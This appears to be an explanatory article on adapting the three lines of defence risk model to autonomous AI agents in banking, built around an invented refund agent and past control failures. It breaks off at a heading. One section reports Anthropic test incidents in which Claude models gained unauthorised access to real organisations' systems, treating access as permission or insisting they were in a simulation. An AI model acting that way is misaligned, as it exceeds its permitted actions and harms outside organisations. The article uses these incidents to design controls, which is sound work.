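# Where the three lines of defence model fails for autonomous AI agents

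## The three lines model and what it assumes

The three lines model divides up the work of controlling risk inside an organisation. The business that takes a risk also manages it and forms the first line. Risk and compliance functions, the second line, advise the business and challenge it. Internal audit, the third line, checks the work of both and tells the board what it finds. The model is most established in banking, where some supervisors require it and many people still use its older name, the three lines of defence.

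The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, opened its 2020 version of the three lines model with the words "Organizations are human undertakings". Some of the work the model covers is now passing from staff to AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that choose and carry out actions through software tools, with little or no approval of each step. Whether a structure built around people can control such systems depends on what the structure needs to work.

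### What each line does

In the IIA (2020) text, first line roles deliver products and services to clients and manage the risks that come with them. Second line roles supply expertise, support, monitoring and challenge. Both are part of management. Internal audit is separate from management and answers to the governing body, which in a company is the board.

In a bank that refunds customers for disputed card payments, for example, the head of the refunds team is in the first line. She sets the amount a clerk may refund alone, requires a colleague's approval for anything larger, and answers for the losses. In the second line, a risk officer writes the bank's rules on payment limits, reads a sample of closed refunds every week, and objects if the team raises its limits just to clear a backlog. The internal auditors, who are the third line, come perhaps once a year. They pull their own sample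 from the payment system to check whether the clerks kept to the limits and whether the risk officer's weekly review would have revealed any breaches.

The team head and the risk officer both report through management, although a bank's chief risk officer often has a direct line to the board as well. The head of internal audit reports to the board because the people being audited include the most senior managers. If the chief executive wanted the backlog gone by the end of the quarter, an auditor who depended on that executive for a job and a budget would have good reason to soften a finding about careless refunds. Under the IIA's text, the board therefore hires and fires the head of audit, approves the audit plan and its resources, and can meet the head of audit without management present. Auditors must also decline to give assurance on anything they run or have recently run, so the board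 needs a qualified third party to provide that assurance. The Chartered IIA's *The three lines of defence*, a policy paper from the profession's UK institute, warns that a badly placed audit function's support to the board can be "fatally undermined".

Internal auditors give the board assurance, meaning an independent judgement, based on evidence, of whether controls work. The IIA uses the word more loosely, applying it to management's own attestations too, but ranks internal audit's assurance as the most objective. It says second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines.

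Firms do not all assign functions to the three lines in the same way. In 2012 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, listed human resources among the second line functions. In 2020 the IIA put human resources in the first line, but acknowledged that some people disagree.

### Where the model came from

Nobody knows who first applied the phrase to companies. Zhivitskaya (2015), in *The practice of Risk Oversight since the Global Financial Crisis*, a doctoral thesis based on interviews and fieldwork in large financial firms, searched for early uses and found them mainly in immunology and warfare. The Basel Committee described something similar in 1999 without using the name. The earliest reference Zhivitskaya could find in the public documents of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator, dates from 2003. The FSA reported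 that "a number of firms had adopted" the approach, with business managers, risk functions and internal audit as the lines. Some consultants later wrote that the FSA had required it. Zhivitskaya found nothing to confirm that, and the FSA's wording seems to describe what firms were already doing. The FSA also noted that each line, including audit, reported to different executive management, whereas the present rule is that audit answers to the board.

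The model spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The chairman of one bank's risk committee told Zhivitskaya that, despite more than a decade in banking, they had heard little about it before 2007 or 2008. After the crisis exposed how poorly many banks understood their own positions, regulators turned to how firms organised risk control internally. In the UK, the Walker review of 2009 made separate risk committees on bank boards standard practice. The IIA issued its first position paper on the three lines in January 2013, adapting a version that two European professional federations had published in 2010, and the Basel Committee wrote the model into its governance principles for banks in 2015. National regulators adopted it too. The Central Bank of the UAE requires banks to incorporate the three lines into their approach to operational risk. The Central Bank of Bahrain, in *Senior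 Management* (2014), also requires firms to be able to demonstrate that the approach "is operating satisfactorily".

In 2020 the IIA dropped the word "defence", reasoning that managing risk also helps an organisation reach its objectives. It also grouped the first and second lines under management, and said that the lines' numbers do not indicate a sequence because all the roles operate at the same time.

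The IIA published the latest version of the model on 8 July 2026 as a statement of position, *Assurance and Advice in Support of Effective Governance*. It keeps the core structure of three roles, gives fuller guidance on accountability, independence and coordination, and distinguishes more clearly between assurance and advice (Mims, 2026, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*). According to the IIA's *Statements of Position* (2026), the board is now the primary audience, and a head of audit who takes on second line duties needs safeguards to protect internal audit's independence. While the text was in draft, the Society for Corporate Governance, a US membership body, urged the IIA to keep the model conceptual and to avoid wording that readers could take as prescriptive (Morrison, 2026, *Society Submits Comment Letter on Draft Update to the Three Lines Model*).

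In *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a reviewer at the risk-software vendor Protecht finds no material difference from 2020 and suspects that the statement and its companion paper on enterprise risk management may expand internal audit's role at the second line's expense. The IIA is promoting "integrated assurance", in which audit, risk and compliance coordinate their work and rely on one another's results. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), a newsletter for boards, cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals in which 9% reported a mature effort and 60% had not started or were at an early stage. The newsletter's section on AI covers its use by the three lines as a tool for tracking control coverage or building dashboards, but does not discuss AI as something the lines must control.

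### How many use it, and whether it works

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) reports that 75% of respondents in a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries said their organisation followed the model. That figure leaves out people who had never heard of the model, so the true share is lower. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% had implemented it, including 96% of those in financial institutions. Both surveys may overstate adoption, because all the respondents work in internal audit, a profession to which the model gives a protected position close to the board, and because a firm can more easily say it has three lines than run them. Still, no rival structure is nearly as widely used. Large technology companies were the exception when Schuett looked. They had internal audit functions,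 but he found no mention of the model in their securities filings.

Schuett searched for studies of the three lines model's effectiveness and found none of high quality. The existing research on whether it reduces risk covers only internal audit. For instance, Carcello and colleagues surveyed 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany and compared audited business units with unaudited ones in the same company. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater decline in risk. The study had a small sample, measured perceived rather than actual risk, and covered only one of the three lines. A study of the 500 largest Danish companies linked first and second line practices to better financial performance, but this does not show that those practices reduce harm.

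Schuett offers some reasons for the gap, which he admits are speculative. Nobody can run a randomised trial on a bank's governance, and because every firm adapts the model to itself, two firms with "three lines" may have too little in common to compare. He treats the scandals that the model failed to prevent as weak evidence against it and its popularity as weak evidence for it. Howard Davies, a former chairman of the FSA, and Maria Zhivitskaya wrote in 2018 that the model's effectiveness remained untested. So a bank that puts an AI agent under its three lines has no measured record showing that the model works even for human staff.

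### The older criticisms

Critics had raised many objections to the three lines model before AI agents were a consideration. In *The “four lines of defence model” for financial institutions*, Arndorfer and Minto (2015) reviewed banking scandals and found four weaknesses in the model.

The most basic problem is pay. First line managers earn their bonuses mostly by bringing in revenue, and control work competes with that. As UBS built up its positions in US mortgage securities before the crisis, general reports diluted the information, and top management did not see the true exposure. The second line struggles to stay independent because its staff deal with the business every day, answer in practice to senior management more than to the board, and may come to share the risk-takers' views. Skill is also a problem, because second line jobs pay less and attract less senior people, who then have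 to challenge complex models and hard-to-value trades. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at Société Générale, held unauthorised positions for more than a year. Back office and risk control staff asked him about the irregularities several times, but he gave untruthful answers and none of them pressed him hard enough.

The last weakness is in internal audit, which chooses its targets from a yearly risk assessment that depends on the judgement of the people making it. At UBS, the auditors correctly chose to review the critical mortgage desk and found control weaknesses, but they took months to finalise the report, which had lost much of its value by then. Arndorfer and Minto's remedy was to treat supervisors and external auditors as a fourth line.

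Other critics doubt layering itself. Several layers of checking can create a false sense of security, since each layer may count on the others. Davies and Zhivitskaya write that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Layers also cost money. One of Zhivitskaya's interviewees imagined a bank where a risk or audit officer shadowed every employee from the opening of an account onwards, and thought it would be safe, expensive and a miserable place to work. Some firms have responded to unclear borders between lines by adding half-lines such as "1.5" or "1B". *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), from FMSB, a standards body for wholesale financial markets, cautions that these can dilute or fragment responsibility.

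Zhivitskaya also noted that the second line depends on information from the first, and that its staff may not realise they see only what the first line chooses to show them. This problem matters a great deal for agents. Adding more layers does not help if they all rely on the same edited information.

Defenders of the model attribute these faults to implementation. The consultancy Oliver Wyman called the three lines a "pervasive but unloved model" and argued that it seems not to work mainly because firms are reluctant to commit to it. Davies and Zhivitskaya had doubts about the evidence but judged it the most carefully articulated risk management system so far. They saw little demand for a new structure among firms or regulators, and thought the task was to make the existing one more effective.

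Turner (2022), in *Three lines of defence*, describes how US regulators fined Citigroup $400 million after finding, among many other problems, no clearly defined roles and responsibilities. Citigroup had barely implemented the model. The failure at Wells Fargo is harder to attribute to poor implementation. Employees there opened accounts in customers' names without consent to meet sales targets, and the bank eventually fired more than 5,300 people. Business managers, risk and compliance staff and auditors all failed to stop the practice. Turner asks whether any version of the three lines could have coped when the pressure came from the top.

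If every control failure is attributed to poor implementation by the bank, as the implementation defence allows, no failure can count against the model's design. The defence becomes useful once someone specifies what good implementation requires, because it is then possible to check whether those conditions still hold when the bank uses an AI agent.

### What has to hold

Three conditions stand out. People rarely state them, because with human staff they hold well enough most of the time.

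**Harm builds up slowly enough for review to catch it.** Arndorfer and Minto describe first line controls as granular and tied to individual transactions, second line controls as daily or periodic, and audit as periodic. The delay between reviews is tolerable when a clerk who misreads a rule makes a few dozen bad refunds before the risk officer finds one in a weekly sample.

In an invented example, a refund agent takes over the clerks' job, deciding and paying 40 refunds a minute around the clock at an average of £120 each. That comes to 57,600 refunds a day, or about £6.9 million. Between one weekly sample and the next, it pays 403,200 refunds worth about £48 million. If it misapplies a rule in one case in a hundred, it makes about 4,000 errors a week, costing roughly £484,000. An auditor who visits once a year arrives after 21 million refunds. Automated controls in the first line can keep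 pace, and Arndorfer and Minto noted that such controls can cover every transaction and pass only the exceptions to a manager. But if the software flags one refund in a hundred, the manager has 576 cases to read every day.

**The model assumes that records do not depend on the honesty of the person checked.** Kerviel's replies worked because the people asking relied on his explanation. In the human refunds team, the auditors avoid this problem by drawing their sample from the payment system, which the clerks do not write to. With the refund agent, the payment system still shows that £120 left the bank, but the customer's claim, the evidence for it and the rule applied may be recorded only in a case note that the agent wrote. If the note is wrong, the risk officer and the auditor can both read it carefully and reach the wrong conclusion, whether or not the agent meant to deceive anyone. Zhivitskaya's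 complaint, that the second line sees only what the first line shows it, applies with more force here because the system under review also produces the evidence.

The model assumes that the three lines do not all fail for the same reason. Three checks catch more faults than one only if their mistakes are at least partly independent. Suppose each line has a one in ten chance of missing a particular fault. If the misses are independent, all three lines miss it one time in a thousand. If a single cause makes all three miss it together, they miss it one time in ten, and the second and third lines add expense without catching anything the first line missed.

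Human organisations also break this condition. Wells Fargo's sales culture and the leadership that protected it affected all three lines at once. But people in different departments, with different training and different bosses, bring some variety without anyone planning it. Software may lack this variety, since a bank might run the refund agent, the risk function's monitoring tool and the auditors' testing tool on the same AI model, perhaps from the same supplier. A type of forged receipt that gets past the agent may then get past the other two. Coordination between the lines can have a similar effect, because auditors who rely on the risk function's results to avoid repeating work also take on its errors.

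## Naming an owner for the agent and fixing what it may do

Control of an AI agent begins in the first line, with the business that deploys it. Before the refund agent pays anyone, the bank has to record that the agent exists, name a person who answers for it, write down which actions it may take alone, and give it access only to the systems those actions require. Banks already do all this for clerks and ordinary software, but an agent fits neither set of procedures well.

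### Listing the agents in use

How many agents a bank has to list depends on what it counts. The main UK figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator. DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026) reports that 105 firms completed the full survey and that 80% of them had deployed agents. Only 2% had agents that start and finish actions with little human involvement at the time, while 46% had agents that act within preset rules and 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions.

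Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% of the surveyed firms expected to use agents for sensitive work such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. The refund agent does the last two, so a bank that runs it is ahead of nearly all these firms and can learn little from their experience. Large trading firms are cautious too. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report.

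Other surveys have produced different results. The non-profit Cloud Security Alliance found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. A global survey that the law firm Burges Salmon summarised found that over half of firms were experimenting with agents and around 21% were past the pilot stage. Differences in wording probably explain much of the gap between 93% and 2%, since an agent that works within preset rules has some autonomy but not broad autonomy. In *An agentic bank?*, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise treating adoption claims cautiously because the industry has no clear definition.

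Loose wording can also keep an agent off a bank's own list, for example if the refunds team calls its system "workflow automation". A definition based on what the software does works better. The bank lists anything in which an AI model's output triggers an action in another system before a person has approved it. Each entry needs the agent's purpose, owner, supplier, model and version, the accounts it logs in with, and the actions it may take alone. Departments will forget some agents when asked, so the bank should also check every login that belongs to no human and every contract with an AI supplier.

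The list also needs updating, because an entry goes out of date as soon as someone connects the agent to another database. In the UK survey, 94% of firms had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems.

### Who answers for the agent

In the IIA's model, a line is a set of roles held by people. When the refund agent takes over the clerks' work, the head of the refunds team remains responsible for that work. She is the agent's owner, the named person in the first line who answers for what it does. The technology department built the agent and runs some of the controls, but it would be a poor owner because it neither sets refund policy nor answers for the losses. The risk officer cannot be the owner, because they would later have to challenge their own decision about what the agent may do.

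The owner must also be able to stop the agent, narrow its permissions and refuse a new version. If a supplier or another department can turn down her requests to do these things, she is the owner in name only.

The UK's FCA published its expectations for agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) on 24 November 2026. They also leave responsibility for compliance with the regulated firm and its senior managers, whether the firm built the system or bought it, as Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*. The FCA expects firms to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates, and which controls can manage those risks in real time and under stress. It also wants them to consider how well their own systems and the services they buy from partners would withstand disruption. The existing Consumer Duty applies in full,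 so a firm must avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and support their financial objectives.

Part of the statement concerns other people's agents. A technology company that offers agents to consumers may need authorisation if those agents arrange credit or make payments, whatever the company calls itself. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) quotes the regulator's concern that AI could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity". Banks should prepare for customers who use agents to deal with them, and work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. The owner of the refund agent therefore has to decide whether the refund agent may settle a claim that another agent submitted.

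A year earlier, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, had told Reuters that the regulator would use existing rules such as the senior managers regime to hold bosses responsible, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). Under that regime, the most senior people in a financial firm each have a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can act against the manager personally for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The inventory entry for the refund agent should therefore name both the head of the refunds team and the senior manager above her.

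It is less settled what counts as reasonable steps when an agent makes 57,600 decisions a day. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA to give guidance by the end of the year on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers over harm caused through AI. The committee's report quoted the FCA's David Geale as saying that individuals were "on the hook". *AI agents and the SMCR* (June 2026), an article by the software vendor Aveni, complained that the FCA had confirmed managers' responsibility without saying what they had to do.

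The Mills Review, the FCA's study of AI in retail finance, was published the same month and describes firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* notes that the review leaves the senior managers regime unchanged, though the law firm expected clarification on how it applies to autonomous AI. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) records that the FCA issued examples of good and poor practice in October to help firms apply the existing rules. O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026) reports the regulator's view that agents need clear limits to protect consumers. A manager can compare her own arrangements with the FCA's examples, but she still has to judge how much evidence is enough.

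### A tool or a member of staff

Some banks describe agents as tools and others as colleagues. BNY, a US bank, has deployed hundreds of "digital employees", according to CIO Dive. The description tends to determine which of a bank's existing controls apply.

If a bank treats the agent as its owner's tool, the owner tests it before use and answers for the results, as she would for a spreadsheet. That makes it clear who is to blame, and it matches the FCA's answer. But the refund agent chooses among actions instead of repeating a fixed calculation, so a test on a few hundred claims will not reveal everything it might do with its access. Tools also often run under the login of the person using them. With the team head's login, the refund agent could do whatever she can do, including raising the payment limits, and the payment system would record her name against thousands of decisions she never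 saw.

Treating the agent as staff solves the login problem. The agent gets its own identity, a job description, a supervisor and a trial period, and the bank's rules on separating duties cover it. But most of what makes people keep to a job description is missing. Software can't lose pay, a job or a career for breaking the rules, as a clerk can. A clerk also understands unwritten limits, such as not opening a colleague's files just because the cabinet is unlocked. And managers who call the agent a digital employee may start to blame it for losses that the regulator will attribute to the managers.

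Under either view, a change of model by the supplier can go unchecked. The bank would give a new clerk a trial period and would test a new version of its own software. But a supplier can replace the model behind the refund agent without changing the agent's name, login or instructions, so neither procedure starts. Suppose the old model misapplied a rule in 1% of cases and the new one does so in 2%. The bank then makes an extra 576 bad refunds a day, worth about £69,000. A risk officer who reads 200 closed cases a week would find four errors on average instead of two. But even with the old model, four or more would turn up by chance in about one week in seven, so the officer could easily dismiss the first bad sample as chance.

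Many firms are exposed to this. Suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms in the UK survey rated highly material. Only 24% of firms said they understood such third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances, according to 凤凰网. Freeths' *FCA's Mills Review*, a law firm's commentary, describes accountability between firms, senior managers, suppliers and model developers as increasingly complex. A bank can deal with part of the problem through a contract that requires notice of any change and lets it stay on the old version for a time. It can then run the new model on saved past claims with known answers, so the owner can compare the results before she accepts it.

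For most purposes, the bank does best to treat the agent as a tool when deciding who is accountable for it, and as a member of staff when deciding what it may access. It should treat a new model as a new recruit.

### Keeping duties apart

Banks have long had a rule that nobody should both make a transaction and check it. Barings, a London merchant bank, collapsed in February 1995 after letting one man do both. The Bank of England's Board of Banking Supervision published its *Report of the Board of Banking Supervision Inquiry into the Circumstances of the Collapse of Barings* that July. Nick Leeson, general manager of the bank's futures business in Singapore, ran both the trading and the back office, which settles and records trades. He hid losing trades in account 88888 and kept it out of the reports that London relied on. London sent Singapore large sums to support the positions without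 matching the money to clients' trades. The losses came to £827 million, more than the bank's capital.

Barings' internal auditors reviewed the Singapore office in the summer of 1994 and reported that its general manager, Leeson, could override the controls, because he could start transactions and then have them settled and recorded on his own instructions. They recommended taking the back office away from him, but he still ran it when the bank failed. According to the inquiry, losses were £208 million at the end of 1994 and grew by another £619 million in the first two months of 1995. The third line had reported the problem months before most of the money was lost, but only management could remove Leeson's access.

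A refund agent that decides claims, releases the money and writes the case notes has the same combination of duties as Leeson had. This matters even if the agent has no motive to hide anything. If it mistakes a forged receipt for a real one, it will approve the claim, pay it and justify the payment in the file, all based on the same error. Delay also costs more than it did with clerks, because in six months, roughly the time Barings had to act on its auditors' advice, the agent would make about 10.5 million refunds worth £1.26 billion.

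The bank can separate these duties without bringing back all the clerks. The agent proposes a refund. The payment system then checks, using fixed rules the agent cannot alter, that the original payment exists, that nobody has already refunded it, that the money is going back to the same card and that the refund is no larger than the payment. A member of the refunds team approves the larger cases after looking at the customer's claim itself, since reading only the agent's summary would add little. Finance staff outside the team match the refunds to the bank's ledger using the payment system's data. The fixed rules cannot determine whether a customer deserved a refund, which the bank left to the agent's judgement, but they limit a mistaken refund to the amount the customer paid and the card they used.

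If a second agent approves what the first one proposes, and both run on the same model, a forged receipt that gets past the first may well get past the second. The arrangement would still satisfy a rule requiring two different logins.

### Limits the agent cannot change

Written permissions need something to enforce them. A hard limit is enforced by a system the agent cannot change, such as a payment system that rejects refunds to any card other than the one used for the purchase. An instruction in the agent's prompt works only if the agent follows it, and a statement in the prompt that an action is impossible may be wrong.

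Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude AI models, described what can follow from such an error in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In four incidents, its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. Each test gave the model a fictional scenario and asked it to retrieve hidden information from a target machine. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. None of the prompts specified which systems were part of the exercise.

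The models reacted differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company from the exercise network and the name matched the fictional target's. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and stopped when it discovered the mistake. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. Its actions affected 15 outside systems and reached a real security company's database.

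The Opus 4.7 case is the most useful for someone setting up a refund agent, because the model treated access as permission. If the refund agent's login also allows changes to customers' addresses, the agent may change an address whenever that seems to help close a claim.

Clearer instructions help. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 was harder to deter. Stronger hints that its surroundings were real barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The figure for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 was about 30%, still far higher than a bank would accept from a payment control.

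Those percentages do not apply to refund work, because the models were being tested on breaking into systems and ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released products. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and notes that the models stayed on their assigned tasks and did not try to hide their actions. The evidence about access applies more readily to refund work. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended.

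Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had deliberately given it access. A bank therefore has to question the access it grants on purpose as well as search for access it granted by accident.

The search can be difficult. Anthropic first looked through about 141,000 test runs in which it believed a model could have had internet access, but missed a further set that had also been connected. It found those runs in August, and they included an incident from January. The misconfiguration was in a test environment run by an outside partner, which Anthropic named as Irregular in its first report, in July. A bank whose supplier hosts its agent could likewise be responsible for a fault in the supplier's systems.

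Before launch, the bank should have someone outside the team that built the agent log in with the agent's credentials and attempt the actions it must never take, such as paying a different card or opening an outside website. The tester should repeat this after any change to the model, the network or the supplier's software. If an attempt succeeds, the agent's instructions forbid the action but no technical control blocks it.

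### Permissions for the refund agent

The FCA's guidance for consumers describes two ways of giving an agent authority, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026): approving each transaction, or letting the agent act within limits set in advance. A bank can combine them. At 40 refunds a minute, staff cannot approve every payment, so the refund agent works within preset limits for ordinary cases and needs approval for large ones, which in this example are those above £500. If one refund in 500 exceeds that threshold, staff have about 115 to approve each day. The owner signs the permissions below, and the risk officer challenges them before launch. The bank also caps the total the agent may pay out.

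| Action | Permission | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the claim and the disputed payment | Alone | A read-only login that opens current cases only |
| Refund up to £500 to the original card | Alone | The payment system checks the card, the amount and any earlier refund |
| Refund more than £500 to the original card | With approval from the refunds team | The payment system holds the money until a staff login releases it |
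| Pay any other card or account | Never | The payment system rejects the request |
| Write a case note | Alone | The case system accepts new notes but blocks changes to old ones |
| Edit customer details | Never | The agent's login has no editing rights |
| Change its own limits, instructions or model | Never | Only technology staff can make changes, after the owner has signed |
| Use the internet or send outside email | Never | The bank's network blocks the connection |

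## Limiting and stopping an agent that acts faster than people can review

An agent with the right permissions can still do a permitted thing wrongly thousands of times before anyone looks. The loss depends on how fast the agent acts, what each mistake costs and how long the bank takes to stop it:

**Loss before the stop = actions per minute × loss per action × minutes to detect, decide and halt**

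The formula should include the time it takes to decide, because someone has to accept that stopping the agent is worth the disruption. People hesitate over that, especially if their monitors often raise false alarms.

### What caps prevent

Suppose a fault makes the refund agent pay £12,000 wherever it should pay £120, and the payment system has no limits. The bank pays out £480,000 a minute. If finance staff compare the totals once a day, the bank could pay out up to £691.2 million before they notice. Even if a team needs only 15 minutes to detect the fault, decide to stop the agent and halt it, the bank still pays out £7.2 million.

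An automatic cap is much quicker. The agent normally pays £288,000 an hour, so the bank might cap it at £350,000 an hour. From the start of an hour, the faulty agent would reach that cap in about 44 seconds, or sooner if ordinary refunds had already used part of the allowance. A cap of £500 per payment would block every £12,000 refund. Under the refund agent's permissions, the payment system would hold these refunds for staff approval, and the queue would grow by 2,400 cases an hour instead of about five. Staff need a standing instruction to treat such a surge as a fault and call the owner, because working through the queue would release the money.

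Neither cap helps if the sums are normal but go to the wrong people. The agent might start approving claims from customers who did receive their goods. Each refund would be below £500 and go back to the original card, and the hourly total would stay at £288,000. If nobody checked until the next day, the loss would reach £6.9 million. Someone has to check the claims themselves, because a lower hourly cap would not catch this fault and would stop the agent whenever claims rose for an innocent reason.

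### Which refunds people should review

If a person had to approve every refund, the agent would save the bank very little, so the bank has to choose which refunds people review. If a reviewer needs 90 seconds to read a claim, checking 2,400 refunds an hour takes 60 reviewers working at all times. Covering nights and weekends takes about 290 people on 35-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

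| What staff review | Cases a day | Hours of reading a day | What gets past them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every refund | 57,600 | 1,440 | Errors that a tired reviewer misses |
| Refunds above £500 | About 115 | About 3 | Any number of small wrong refunds |
| A random 1% of refunds | 576 | About 14 | Most individual errors, though a common fault soon shows up |

Requiring a person to approve large claims costs little and stops the most expensive single mistakes. But a dishonest customer who learns the threshold can submit several claims just below it, such as £499 each if the threshold is £500.

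Sampling works better against the fault that no cap catches. If every refund is wrong, the first bad case reaches a reviewer after about 100 refunds on average, which takes two and a half minutes and costs the bank about £12,000. If only one refund in a hundred is wrong, the first bad case takes about four hours to reach a reviewer, but the bank has still made only about 100 bad refunds by then. These figures assume that someone reads each sampled claim promptly, can recognise the error and acts on a single bad case, although a careful reviewer may want to see several.

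A third approach is to require approval for actions that nobody can undo. This suits an agent that does many kinds of work, such as one that edits files, which are easily restored, and also sends letters to customers. It does not help the bank choose which refunds need approval, because all are equally hard to recover once the money reaches a customer's card. The bank can make refunds easier to undo by having the payment system hold each one for 24 hours. A daily check can then cancel a whole day of faulty payments before any money leaves, but honest customers wait a day longer. The bank could reduce these delays by holding only the refunds it has most reason to doubt, such as those to newly opened accounts, but the check could then stop only those refunds.

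The refund agent needs both approval for large refunds and review of a random sample, since one check may catch a fault that the other misses.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Well before AI agents existed, software was causing losses faster than people could react. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how this happened.

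In the days before, Knight had installed new code on the eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the setting that had once activated it. Knight had also moved the counter that the old code relied on to detect when an order was complete, and had not retested the code. When the market opened, the missed server kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold.

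The server turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. In the formula, that is about 89,000 trades a minute for 45 minutes, at an average loss of about $115 each. That loss is about the size of one refund, so the damage came from the speed of the trading and the delay in stopping it.

Between about 8:01 that morning and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that named the error. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the open, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen lagged when volumes were high, raised no alarms and did not display the limits, so whoever watched it had to remember them.

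Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while the orders continued. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which then developed the same fault.

The SEC concluded that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the event. It also criticised Knight's compliance review, which had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

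### What Citigroup's limits blocked and what they let through

Citigroup had many more automatic limits than Knight when one of its London traders made a typing error on 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives a minute-by-minute account. The trader meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units, which created an order worth $444 billion across 349 stocks. A price feed was down, so the system multiplied the quantity by minus one instead of by the price. The trader saw minus 58,000,000 in the value field and took it for the intended sale.

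At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some came from hard blocks, which traders could not override. These cancelled 58 of the stock orders, worth $248 billion. The rest came from soft blocks, which the trader dismissed all at once without reading the full list. A last box showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The trading system refused another seven orders and began to sell the remaining $189 billion in small slices meant to last the rest of the day. The system's own controls suspended orders worth $163 billion as they ran. By the time the trader cancelled everything at 09:10, Citigroup had sold shares worth $1.4 billion. It lost $48 million, and a broad index of European shares briefly fell by just over 4%.

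The limits therefore stopped most of the order, and the slow selling schedule gave the trader time to notice the rest. But London lacked the most important limit, a hard block on the total value of a basket, which Citigroup's New York desk had had since 2013. The FCA found that this block would have cancelled the entire order. Another control, which suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved too far, was too loose because staff had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% at the start of the Covid pandemic and had not reviewed it since.

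Human monitoring added almost nothing. The team that normally watched these trades was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts. Its staff were phoning colleagues and reading news services to find out why the market had dropped. Another team's software had filtered out most of the alerts it should have shown, and as a result the team did not raise the matter until 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, when it sent an email. The trader had noticed the problem after about 11 minutes and needed another three minutes and several attempts to cancel the order.

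Citigroup's second and third lines had found part of the problem in 2020. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, internal audit reported that August that nobody was checking whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate, and the systems it named included the order system used in 2022. Compliance staff reported a similar weakness in October 2020. The two regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million.

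The same notice describes a May 2021 incident in which Citigroup's system sent an exchange about 600 orders a second for a single client order. The exchange noticed the abnormal activity at 14:27, and Citigroup's staff had stopped it by 14:45, after more than a million orders. When technicians had switched off one check months earlier because another system duplicated it, a software bug had disabled other controls too. Citigroup's monitoring staff saw nothing because their alerts came from one of the disabled controls.

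The lesson about soft blocks applies most directly to the refund agent. A warning that the agent's login can dismiss is not a hard limit, even if it is labelled as one. The 2021 incident shows why the access tests run after each software change should include a payment that the caps should reject.

### What trading rules require

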